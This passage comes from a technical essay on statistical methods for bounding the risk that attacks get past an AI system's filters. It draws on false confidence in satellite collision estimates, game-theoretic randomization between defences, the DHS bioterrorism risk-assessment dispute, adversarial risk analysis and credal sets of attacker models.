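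Dropping the addition rule is not enough, because two beliefs that add up to 0.999 would be almost as misleading as two that add up to 1. Balch and colleagues adopt a stricter condition from Martin and Liu, the validity criterion. For every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1,

Pr(belief in A ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α

where the probability refers to repetitions of the data. A belief of 95% or more in a false claim may thus occur in at most 5% of repetitions. By the theorem, no posterior density can satisfy this for all claims.

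Ordinary confidence regions can limit how often a false claim receives high belief. Suppose the analyst has a 95% confidence region, assigns 95% belief to every claim that is true for all values in the region, and assigns zero belief to every other claim. A false claim can then receive 95% belief only if the region misses the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time. For satellites, Balch and colleagues propose drawing a 99.9% region around each object's predicted position and moving the satellite whenever the two regions overlap, with an allowance for the objects' size. If the tracking errors are normally distributed and unbiased, at most 0.227% of encounters can then end in a collision.

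An analyst with a single question could check whether false confidence affects it. Martin demands validity for every claim because statisticians write software for other people and can't predict what those people will ask. That is a good reason for a general-purpose method, but a weaker one for a regulator who has written down the claim in advance.

A single confidence region is a crude summary, since it offers only one level of belief. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews a finer method. An inferential model, in Martin's sense, is any rule that turns data into degrees of belief. The recommended kind gives each candidate value q a "possibility",

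π(q) = Pr(L(X, q) ≤ L(x, q))

Here x is the actual data, X is data that could arise if q were the true value, and L(x, q) is the probability of x under q divided by the highest probability of x under any value. The possibility of q is the chance, if q were true, of data that fit q at least as badly as the actual data do. A claim's possibility is the highest possibility of any value it includes, and the belief in the claim is 1 minus the possibility that it is false.

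For the clean record of 3,000 attacks, the possibility of a risk of 0.001 is about 0.054, and higher risks are less possible still. The belief that the risk is at most 0.001 is therefore 94.6%, close to the other methods' 95%. The belief that it is higher is zero, because a risk of exactly zero fits the record perfectly. The methods disagree about class 3, which has six clean tests. The inferential model assigns zero belief both to "q₃ is at most 0.001" and to "q₃ is above 0.001". A Bayesian with a uniform prior is 99.3% sure that q₃ is above 0.001, and would be just as sure after six clean tests of a system that no class 3 attack can break.

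Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, points out that many methods satisfy the validity criterion, including some that are almost uninformative, and proposes comparing them by measures such as the average size of their confidence sets. Martin (2026) doesn't expect statisticians to give up probability soon, so *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* derives an ordinary probability distribution from a valid model. The distribution keeps some of the model's guarantees, such as credible sets with exact coverage, but can't protect against false confidence for every claim.

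### Confidence distributions

Some statisticians think the remedy goes too far. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior but needs no prior. *Confidence distribution (CD)* (2007) defines it by its quantiles. The point below which 95% of the distribution lies is the upper end of a 95% one-sided confidence interval, and the same holds for every other percentage. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) shows that a confidence distribution avoids the satellite problem.

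They construct the distribution directly for the distance between the satellites. The confidence in a collision is the probability that two objects exactly R apart would produce an estimated distance at least as large as the observed one. The Bayesian calculation instead starts with a posterior for the two-dimensional displacement and derives the distance from it, which introduces the outward bias.

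Cunen and colleagues simulated satellites that just barely collide, with R at 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99. They drew 100,000 estimates of the distance at each of several noise levels. The Bayesian probability of a miss rises with the noise, and once the standard deviation passes about 6.2, it is above 95% for every possible estimate. At every noise level, the confidence distribution gives more than 95% confidence in a miss for only about 5% of the estimates. In one example, the estimated distance is 5.00 and the standard deviation is 2.50. The Bayesian 90% interval for the distance runs from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes a collision, while the confidence distribution's interval runs from 0 to 8.63. The Bayesian probability of a collision is just under 5%, compared with a confidence of 22%.

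This convincingly answers the question operators ask, but the guarantee covers only claims that the distance lies in some interval. A confidence distribution is still additive, so the theorem applies to it too, and Balch and colleagues note that such distributions do produce false confidence in other claims. An analyst who needs to know something else about the satellites has to construct a new distribution from the data, because deriving one from the old distribution can reintroduce false confidence.

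### Whether the low probability is right

Many people at first see nothing wrong with the calculation. Space is vast and collisions are rare, so someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should expect them to miss. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the theorem, and several commenters made this objection. One compared the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole and noting that, before the shot, everyone would have expected the bullet to land elsewhere. Another argued that an operator who already has evidence of a collision course does not become more confident of safety when a sensor starts to fail, because new, noisy data would still raise the estimated risk of collision, only more slowly.

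A commenter more sympathetic to the essay imagined two analysts, one 70% sure that the satellites are safe and the other 99.9% sure. The second sounds better informed but may have hardly any data. The commenter still took the lesson to be "be careful", not to give up ordinary statistics. The essay's author agreed that the satellite case is obvious once stated, but said people miss the same error elsewhere.

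In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman argue on behalf of NASA's collision-avoidance programme that operators have no duty to act on ambiguous data. If all you know about two cars is that both are somewhere in a large car park, they are probably not next to each other. Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low probability based on such vague information doesn't show that a satellite is safe. But moving a satellite interrupts its work and has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and operators already live with about 95% of potential collisions, which involve debris too small to track. Hejduk and colleagues also examined encounters with poor tracking data involving twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018. One day before closest approach, the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have required 33 manoeuvres, while a rule based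 on overlapping 95% regions would have required 335.

Balch and colleagues call this attitude "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk", because the computed probability doesn't distinguish confirmed safety from ignorance. Hejduk has since moved closer to their view. In the 2025 paper, Hejduk, Carpenter and their co-authors accept that false confidence is a problem and recommend testing the hypothesis that the distance is small. The operator would dismiss an encounter only if the p-value is below about 1%, so at most about 1% of real collisions would go unflagged. Carpenter and colleagues put the prior chance of a collision at about one in a million per encounter, so missed collisions would be very rare overall. They compared the p-value with the computed probability on 19,317 recorded encounters, each altered to produce one hit and one miss, and the p-value gave the better trade-off between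 missed collisions and false alarms.

The two sides average over different things. Take 1,000 encounters where the uncertainty is ten times the combined size and the estimate points to a direct hit. A Bayesian with a flat prior expects about five collisions. If true displacements are spread evenly over the area, about five will happen, so the Bayesian is well calibrated. But in each of those five cases, the Bayesian was 99.5% sure of safety. Martin concedes that people who believe their prior need not worry about the theorem, since they judge their performance on average over that prior. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior being accurate, and a flat prior usually represents a lack of information rather than a known spread of displacements.

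The Bayesian number can be adequate for deciding whether to move the satellite, since a 0.5% collision probability is fifty times the usual threshold. But it is misleading as a certificate of safety, because the analyst would have reported at least a 99.5% probability of no collision whatever the data.

### An analogy with the search for attacks

Developers would like to say that no working attack exists in some space of inputs. Balch and colleagues write about satellites, not AI systems, so applying their work to this claim is an analogy, though they suspect that false confidence is severe in other problems where failures occupy a bounded region.

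The likeness is closest when the analyst gives real weight to complete safety. Recall the engineer who thought there was a 50% chance that the filter blocks class 3 completely, and who was 87.5% sure after six clean tests. Suppose that in fact 1 in 100 class 3 attacks works. Six random tests then all fail 94% of the time, so the engineer nearly always ends up 87.5% sure of something false. After 100 clean tests the credence would be 99%, and a system with this weakness passes 100 tests 37% of the time. As with the satellites, the weakness is a fixed fact, the evidence is too poor to reveal it, and the addition rule turns a low credence in danger into a high credence in safety. (The theorem itself doesn't cover this prior, which puts half its weight on a single value and so has no finite peak.)

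A valid method would assign no belief to the claim that q₃ is exactly zero, however many random tests found no attack, because a tiny positive q₃ would fit those results almost as well. Random tests can support an upper limit on q₃, but only exhaustive testing or a proof can support the claim that no attack exists.

With fewer clean tests, the engineer's credence in safety falls back towards 50%, so this case doesn't show probability dilution, in which worse evidence makes danger look less likely. Dilution occurs in the satellite calculation because a flat prior over a large area gives almost no weight to a collision, whereas the engineer's prior gives equal weight to danger and safety.

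A posterior can also be falsely confident that a system is unsafe. Suppose testers launch 600 attacks in each of 100 classes, all without success. A Bayesian with an independent uniform prior on each class's success rate is more than 99% sure that at least one rate is above 0.005, even if every rate is actually zero. The combinations in which all 100 rates are below 0.005 form a small convex region, like the collision circle, but here the small region represents safety. This false alarm is less dangerous than false assurance, but it could hold back a safe system.

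Martin's result about weighted sums applies when the attack distribution is fixed and known, because the risk Σ pᵢqᵢ is then a weighted sum of the success rates qᵢ. With enough data for the estimates to be roughly normal, claims about this risk should be safe from false confidence. If the attacker always uses the weakest class, the risk is the largest of the qᵢ, which is not a weighted sum, so the result no longer gives that protection.

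The argument from rarity also fails against such an attacker. Hejduk and colleagues can accept a small chance of collision because debris doesn't steer towards satellites, whereas an attacker seeks out the rare input that works.

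## Attackers who choose in response to the defence

Predicting where a piece of debris will go doesn't change its path, but a prediction about an attacker can become false because the defender acts on it. Suppose a developer can run one of two filters, defence A or defence B, and attackers know two techniques, a and b. The table gives the probability that an attack succeeds:

| | Attack a | Attack b |
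|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Defence B | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The developer is 90% sure from past logs that the next attack will be attack a. On that estimate, defence A has a risk of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, and defence B has a risk of 0.092. The developer installs A and states a risk of 0.029. An attacker who learns this uses attack b and succeeds with probability 0.20, about seven times the stated risk. The 90% may have been well calibrated, but it applied to attackers who weren't yet responding to defence A.

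Revising the credence doesn't solve the problem. A developer who now expects b installs B and states a risk of 0.02. Attackers who hear of the change go back to a and succeed with probability 0.10, which makes A look like the better choice again.

### Randomizing

The developer can stop this cycle by choosing the filter at random for each attack. If A runs with probability x, attack a succeeds with probability 0.10 − 0.09x and attack b with probability 0.02 + 0.18x. The two probabilities are equal, at about 0.073, when x is 8/27, or about 30%. Even an attacker who knows x then gains nothing by preferring one technique. Without randomizing, the lowest success probability the developer can guarantee is 0.10, by always running B.

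The attacker can do a similar calculation. If attack a makes up a share y of the attacks, the risk is 0.20 − 0.19y under defence A and 0.02 + 0.08y under defence B. The two risks are equal when y is 2/3, again at 0.073. Either side can therefore hold the risk at 0.073 whatever the other does.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures always agree when each side has a finite list of options and one side's gain is the other's loss. If Lᵢⱼ is the chance that attack j succeeds against defence i, and xᵢ and yⱼ are the probabilities with which the two sides use their options, then

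minₓ maxᵧ Σ xᵢyⱼLᵢⱼ = maxᵧ minₓ Σ xᵢyⱼLᵢⱼ

This is the minimax theorem. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald used it to connect worst-case guarantees with Bayesian ones by treating the yⱼ as a prior. For any prior, a Bayesian picks the defence with the lowest expected risk, which is called the Bayes risk.

| Credence in attack a | Bayesian's choice | Bayes risk | Risk if the attacker knows the choice |
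|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 90% | A | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| 67% | A or B | 0.073 | 0.20 or 0.10 |
| 50% | B | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| 0% | B | 0.020 | 0.10 |

The "least favourable" prior is the one with the highest Bayes risk. Here it assigns a two-thirds probability to attack a. Attack b can do the most damage, but a developer who is certain of b installs B and faces a risk of only 0.02, so that prior is less unfavourable. By the minimax theorem, the Bayes risk under the least favourable prior equals the best worst-case guarantee, so a developer who assumes nothing about the attacker's choice and a Bayesian with this prior quote the same number.

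They need not do the same thing, however. Under the least favourable prior, A and B have the same expected risk, so the Bayesian has no reason to randomize and may install A. The stated risk is still 0.073, but only the 30–70 mix guarantees it. If A is installed, an attacker who knows this succeeds with probability 0.20.

The least favourable prior does not have to be anyone's belief, because it comes entirely from the four success rates. If engineers repaired defence A so that b succeeded against it only 5% of the time, the least favourable probability of a would fall from 2/3 to 1/4, even though nobody had learned anything about attackers.

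The mix that provides this guarantee raises the risk from 0.029 to 0.073 if the developer's 90% credence is right and attackers don't respond to the defence. Suppose the attacker may learn the developer's policy and respond to it, and that the 90% holds otherwise. Always running A is then best if the chance of such a response is below about 26%, and the mix is best if it is higher. So the choice between the Bayesian and worst-case policies depends on another credence, about whether the attacker adapts.

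### What the guarantee needs

The limit depends on the success rates being right. If b actually succeeds against A 40% of the time, the mix lets through 13% of b attacks instead of 7.3%. A developer who has only test results can fill the table with upper confidence bounds. If each of the four bounds has 98.75% confidence, all four hold together with at least 95% confidence, and so does the limit calculated from them.

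With the 30–70 mix, each attack succeeds 7.3% of the time, so the upper limit holds even if the attacker isn't trying to do the most damage. Only the claim that the developer can't do better requires opposed interests. Some attackers may prefer attack a because it takes less work, and a developer who knew this could safely run A more often. If one attack does more harm than the other when it succeeds, the table has to show expected harm instead of probabilities.

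The random draw also has to stay secret until the attacker has committed to an attack. An attacker who sees the draw uses attack b against filter A and attack a against filter B, which raises the risk of the mix to 0.13 and makes always running B the better choice. The regret bounds for online learning depend on the same secrecy. Stucchio, the critic of Steinhardt's essay, asks why an opponent who can predict every other part of a program couldn't predict its random number generator. In practice, keeping the generator's seed secret solves this, provided the seed doesn't leak. The draw must also be fresh for each attack, because an attacker can gradually work out which filter is running if it never changes.

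### The dispute over bioterrorism

US officials faced the problem of attackers who respond to defences when they tried to rank biological weapons by risk. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of 28 biological agents using probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. An event tree divides an attack into steps, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and releasing it, and experts assign a probability to each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path by the harm at its end gives the path's contribution to the total risk. The assessment assigned probabilities to the terrorists' decisions just as it did to chance events.

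At DHS's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee called it inappropriate to rely solely on experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions, and wrote that such a probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS to correct the assessment's faults before basing decisions on it, but still considered probability theory suited to the task. In the models it proposed, chance events still have probabilities, while terrorists observe the defences and then choose whatever best serves their aims.

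*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, illustrates the criticism with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The method goes wrong if the experts' probabilities ignore how attractive each plan is to the attacker. Multiplying probabilities is not itself a mistake, since many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large total risk.

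Two defenders of the method, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, replied before the final report appeared. Their letter of May 2008, which DHS attached to its review of the committee's draft, described a poll of seven risk experts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk analysis and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying only on these methods, but wanted to supplement them rather than abandon them. The experts were answering a question about the method in general, and some may not have known the DHS assessment. DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

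Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) then argued in a journal article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural hazards or engineered systems. In the note attached to their letter, Ezell and von Winterfeldt explained that analysts would start from the present defences, assess the probabilities of attack, and reassess them whenever the defences change. For instance, equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would deter some terrorists from using such missiles, so the old probability would no longer apply. They conceded that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part to assess, but argued that experts can more easily compare them, judging for example that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one.

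Reassessment works well if attackers give up after a new defence or take years to respond to it. In the two-filter example, reassessment reproduces the cycle between A and B, with the developer always responding to the attackers' previous choice.

Brown, who had served on the committee, and Cox replied with hypothetical cases in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too hard, that leaves the third, and the ranking is self-defeating. If the attacker is instead unsure what will work and picks the top-ranked attack, even a random ranking is self-fulfilling.

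Another of Brown and Cox's cases doesn't depend on the attacker seeing DHS's rankings, which DHS could keep secret. Both sides know that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 on city A and 0.6 on city B. A successful attack would kill a million people in an unprotected city. The defender can protect one city heavily, reducing the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, reducing the deaths in either to 200,000. Under the conventional analysis, the defender expects an attack on B, the easier target, and puts all the protection there. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, and switch to A if it wouldn't. In that case, protecting only B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both cities saves 576,000. The conventional choice is worse even though the defender's 0.6 is accurate, because the attacker has better information.

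A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out is left with several possible sets of attack probabilities. Brown and Cox recommend the option whose highest expected loss over these sets is lowest. In their example, the expected deaths are:

| What the attacker can find out | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
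| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work.) Protecting both cities is safer by this rule, although it doubles expected deaths in the case the conventional analysis assumes.

Detailed records of past attacks can also mislead the defender, because a success rate reflects who chose each attack as well as how well the system resists it. In another of Brown and Cox's cases, which uses invented figures, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time (505 of 1,100) and attacks of type B only 11% (110 of 1,011). Elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded with 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers with 5% and 10%. If the defender strengthens the defence against A because of its higher overall success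 rate, and both groups switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

Brown and Cox show that a fixed probability of attack can lead to a bad decision when the attacker responds to the defence, but their cases are invented and so are not evidence of how often real attackers do this. Ezell and von Winterfeldt accept that terrorists adapt and see a use for game theory. The remaining dispute is whether an expert's direct estimate of an attacker's choice is a good enough starting point.

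### Deriving the probabilities from the attacker's aims

Adversarial risk analysis keeps the probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as a remedy for two weaknesses: conventional risk analysis can't represent an opponent's strategic thinking, and game theory usually assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, although in practice attackers hide theirs.

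As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain, the defender solves the attacker's decision problem and treats everything unknown in it as random. Let U(d, a) be the value to the attacker of using attack a against defence d, and Π(d) the probability that the attacker gives to defence d. The attacker's best choice is

A* = the attack a that maximizes Σ U(d, a) Π(d), summed over the defences d

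Because the defender is unsure of U and Π, A* is random as well. A computer draws many possible pairs of U and Π, finds the best attack for each pair, and calculates the share of draws in which each attack is best. The defender uses these shares as probabilities for the next attack and picks the defence with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the developer in the two-filter example knows that the attacker only wants to get through, but doesn't know which defence the attacker expects. An attacker who assigns probability w to defence A prefers attack a when w is below 8/27 and attack b when it is above. If the developer treats every w from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the probability of a is about 30% and the probability of b about 70%. Defence A then has a risk of 0.144 and defence B a risk of 0.044, so the developer installs B instead of A, which had looked better based on the logs.

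An attacker who follows this reasoning will expect B and use a, which succeeds with probability 0.10. A developer who foresees that will install A, and an attacker who foresees the switch to A will use b. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, and the same difficulty arises when two learning systems model each other. Banks and colleagues would stop at the level of the attacker's thinking about which the defender has no more information, and use a non-informative distribution for that level. They also cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

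Stopping is reasonable in practice, but the answer can depend on where the analyst stops and what they assume at that point. The uniform distribution for w was one such assumption. If the developer had been sure that the attacker expected B, the same method would have recommended A. The 30–70 mix avoids the regress because the attacker can't exploit it even after working out the whole argument.

If the attacker sees the defence before acting, the defender doesn't need to guess what the attacker expects. Each defence has its own distribution of likely responses, which depends on the attacker's aims and abilities. Banks and colleagues show that in this case their method gives the same solution as game theory with incomplete information, where the attacker is one of several types and the defender has a prior over the types.

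The defender may also not know how the attacker makes decisions. Banks and colleagues call this "concept uncertainty" and handle it by mixing models of the attacker, for example with a one-third chance each of an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who thinks one step ahead. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies adversarial risk analysis to planning a convoy's route through a city during an insurgency, with a prior over the type of opponent. In a designed experiment, the traveller gained an advantage from using the method. In this simple model the opponent knows all the payoffs and costs, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts real insurgents.

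### The cost of planning for the worst

Banks and colleagues also object that game theory tends to produce "pessimistic and expensive solutions". A defender who expects every opponent to cause as much harm as they can has to buy costly protection, although many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter in the National Research Council's report, defends planning for the worst case. In one of its models, the defender chooses defences that minimize the damage from the worst attack terrorists could afford. The chapter admits that this is very conservative, but adds, "that is what good management does". It also notes that the result for the defender only improves if terrorists have some other aim.

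That is true of the damage, but the defender has already spent the money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy organisation, criticised the DHS assessment for emphasising catastrophic scenarios and giving little weight to what is known about adversaries' intentions and capabilities. In its view, a government can't use such an assessment to judge how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with ordinary infectious disease.

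The two-filter example shows how much such knowledge can help. Suppose every attacker knows which defence is running, but only one in ten has the skill to use b. Under defence A, nine in ten attackers have to use a, and the risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. The developer first stated the same figure, but now it still holds after publication, because the 90% describes what attackers can do and not what they will choose. The 30–70 mix would let through two and a half times as many attacks. If more than a third of attackers can use b, however, the mix becomes the better policy. The NCSC's account of the attacks of autumn 2026 suggests that new tools can spread a skill quickly.

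*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) proposes that analysts of communication networks report two figures. The first is the worst-case risk, which gives a floor on performance against any attacker in the model. The second is the risk when attacker and defender each pursue their own aims, so that the attacker also weighs the drawbacks of an attack, such as the power needed for jamming or the chance of detection. The second figure is usually more realistic, but it is only as reliable as the model of the attacker's aims.

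Such a model is especially hard to build for an open-weight AI system, whose parameters anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the frameworks security analysts use to describe attackers work better for investigating past intrusions than for reasoning about attackers who have not yet acted, which developers have to do before a release. Randomizing between the filters doesn't help either, because attackers who run the system on their own computers control any random draw it makes. The best worst-case limit for the two filters is then defence B's 0.10, assuming attackers can't remove the filter.

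## Bounds over a set of attacker models

The developer with two filters could state a risk of 0.029 by trusting a single credence, or 0.073 by guarding against every mix of attacks. Suppose the evidence shows that between 80% and 90% of attacks will be attack a, whichever filter is running, but doesn't favour any figure within that range. With defence A, the risk is then between 0.029 and 0.048, so the developer can install A and state a limit of 0.048.

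That range is a small credal set. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and the statistician Peter Walley wrote an influential book on such models in 1991. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, give the standard definitions. For a credal set C and an event E, the lower and upper probabilities are

P̲(E) = min P(E) and P̄(E) = max P(E), over all P in C

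The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. In the example, attack a has a lower probability of 0.8 and an upper probability of 0.9, so attack b has 0.1 and 0.2. A guarantee over the set is the upper probability that the next attack succeeds:

R̄ = max Σ pᵢqᵢ, over all attack distributions p in C

A set can represent two kinds of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Levi distinguished someone who has a definite credence but can't state it exactly from someone whose evidence doesn't justify a definite credence. Levi and Walley were mainly interested in the second, which is also the usual case with future attackers.

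Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example illustrates the difference between a known and an unknown probability. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. A credal set in which blue has any probability from 0 to 2/3 fits both if people judge each bet by its lowest probability of winning. Some economists instead explain the choices by people's suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, a suspicion that is reasonable when the opponent is an attacker.

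### Drawing the set

The size of the guarantee depends on which distributions the developer includes. In the running example of 3,000 clean tests, a 95% bound can cover all the distributions in a set at once, because the tests constrain only the success rates.

A developer can define the set by capping the ratio between each class's share of real attacks and its share of the tests. If no class can exceed ten times its tested share, the limit is at most ten times the 0.000998 that holds under the test profile, or about 0.01. The developer doesn't need to know which class is weak. However, the cap assumes that no attack will come from an untested class, because ten times a tested share of zero is still zero.

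A second way is to give each class a range. Suppose the developer expects class 1 to make up 5–15% of attacks, class 2 10–30%, class 3 0–3%, class 4 15–35% and class 5 30–60%. In the worst case, class 3 makes up 3% of attacks. Its six clean tests are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.39, so the limit is 0.03 × 0.39, or about 0.012. The ranges for the other classes hardly matter, because those classes had many more tests.

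Logs can supply such a range if the attackers' habits stay the same. If none of 100 logged attacks came from class 3, that class's share is at most 3.6% with 97.5% confidence. Combining this with a 97.5% bound on the success rates keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more. The limit is then 0.017, whatever the proportions of the other four classes.

A contamination set is useful when the developer trusts the test profile for most attacks but not all. It assumes that a share 1 − ε of attacks follows the profile and that the remaining ε can have any distribution over classes. Suppose ε = 0.05 and all attacks come from tested classes. In the worst case, the whole 5% falls in class 3, whose share becomes 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 = 0.0519, and the limit is 0.0519 × 0.39, or about 0.020. If the 5% can come from an untested class, all of those attacks might succeed, and the limit rises to 0.051. In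 general, if an untested class may have probability ε, testing other classes cannot bring the limit below ε.

The developer can also include every distribution within a certain total variation distance of the test profile. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A distance of 0.05 lets 5% of all attacks move into class 3, so the limit is again about 0.020.

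The table compares these sets, first with the original tests and then with 300 more clean tests in class 3. "Test profile" means the original shares in both columns.

| Attack distributions in the set | Original tests | 300 more in class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test profile only | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| No class above ten times its tested share | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| The ranges for class shares above | 0.012 | 0.0019 |
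| 5% contamination, tested classes only | 0.020 | 0.0016 |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.05, tested classes only | 0.020 | 0.0016 |
| Any mix of tested classes | 0.39 | 0.013 |
| 5% contamination, untested class possible | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The extra tests improve most of these limits more than narrowing the set by any plausible amount would. They don't help with the ratio cap, because in its worst case class 1 grows from 7.8% to 78% of attacks.

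Contamination can represent adaptive attackers. If at most 5% of attacks come from people who know exactly where the system is weak, and the rest come from people with settled habits, the limit of 0.020 holds whichever tested classes the 5% choose. But attackers also decide how many attacks to send, so their share can exceed 5%. Japan's daily breach reports rose about fivefold between September and October 2026. If a new kind of attacker caused the whole increase, that group accounted for about four fifths of October's reports, and a 5% allowance would have been far too small.

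### Lists of attackers

A drawback of distance-based sets is that someone has to choose the radius. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) object that this choice comes from outside the data, and that the worst distribution inside the radius may not correspond to anything recognisable. They instead start from a short list of situations a system could meet and include every mixture of them. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the risks in the listed situations, so the highest risk over the whole set occurs in one of those situations.

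A developer could list attacker models in the same way. Suppose the first entry is ordinary users whose attacks follow the test profile, with a limit of 0.0010. The second is a group that puts a fifth of its attacks into class 3, with a limit of 0.079. The guarantee is then 0.079 for any mix of the two groups. It doesn't cover attackers the developer forgot to list.

Mixing does matter for predictions about several attacks. Suppose there are two possible attackers, one who uses class 3 for a third of attacks and one who uses it for two thirds, and each is equally likely to be the one attacking. The probability that the next two attacks both come from class 3 is then (1/9 + 4/9)/2, or 5/18. Squaring the average share of one half would give only 1/4. The two figures differ because the first attack is evidence about who is attacking, so the attacks are not independent.

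Venkatesh and colleagues also include disagreement about labels in the set. In a simulation, two labelling rules disagree in only one region of the inputs. As the inputs move through that region, the total uncertainty rises sharply, although the size of the input shift stays constant. Similarly, the judges who decide whether an attack succeeded may agree about blunt requests and disagree about elaborate ones, in which case a shift towards class 3 would add doubt about what counts as a success.

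Testers can sometimes avoid estimating the share of each class of demand. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider stress tests that give difficult demands a larger share than they have in real use. If the testers identified the difficult classes correctly and the success rate within each class stays the same, the real risk is no higher than the risk in the tests. Salako and colleagues attach a confidence below 100% to this argument because the testers may have misjudged which classes are difficult. An adaptive attacker can also invalidate the argument by giving the weakest class a larger share than the testers did.

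### What 99% confidence is worth

Credal sets can also express doubt about the system by including many priors for its failure rate. Engineers sometimes argue informally that because they are 99% confident of a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, they can safely treat a rate below 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues examined this argument after hearing similar reasoning during the licensing of Sizewell B.

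Suppose an expert is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most y with confidence 1 − x. Many distributions fit this statement. The most pessimistic one puts the probability 1 − x exactly at y, the highest rate allowed there, and the remaining x at a failure rate of 1. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is the mean of this distribution:

(1 − x)y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

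For 99% confidence in 1 in 100,000, the result is 0.01001, or about 1 in 100, so the informal argument is too optimistic by a factor of ten. Since the result is always at least x, the doubt limits the claim however small y is. To support 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000.

The formula is the same as for contamination by an untested class, with x in place of ε. A developer who is 95% sure that the risk is at most 0.001, and says nothing about the other 5%, can claim only that the expected risk is at most 0.051. The Bayesian with a uniform prior was also 95% sure that the risk was at most 0.001 after the 3,000 clean tests, but expected a risk of 0.00033, about 150 times lower than 0.051. That posterior puts nearly all of the remaining 5% just above 0.001, which "95% sure" alone doesn't convey.

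A cautious figure for one question may be a poor guide to another, and Bishop and colleagues warn that each question needs its own worst-case prior. For example, the expert is 99% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and a system with that rate survives 1,000 independent attacks 99% of the time. The lowest probability of surviving the next 1,000 attacks that fits the expert's statement is therefore 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Calculating it from the claim of about 1 in 100 would instead give 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

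Operation without failures soon rules out the most extreme possibility, a system that always fails. In one of their examples, the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. This at first supports a claim of only 0.0105, because the remaining 1% doubt allows for a system that always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, the claim improves to 0.00057. The worst case for the 1% doubt is now a failure rate of about 2%, which would produce 50 demands without a failure about 37% of the time.

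Yet the claim can never fall below 0.0005, because the worst prior puts all of the expert's 99% at exactly that value. Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative, since most experts would eventually believe in a lower rate. One solution is for the expert to give some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. Enough clean tests can then bring the claim arbitrarily close to zero. An expert might defend such a belief for a very simple program with a formal proof of correctness, but it would be much harder to defend for a chatbot.

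### Conservative Bayesian inference

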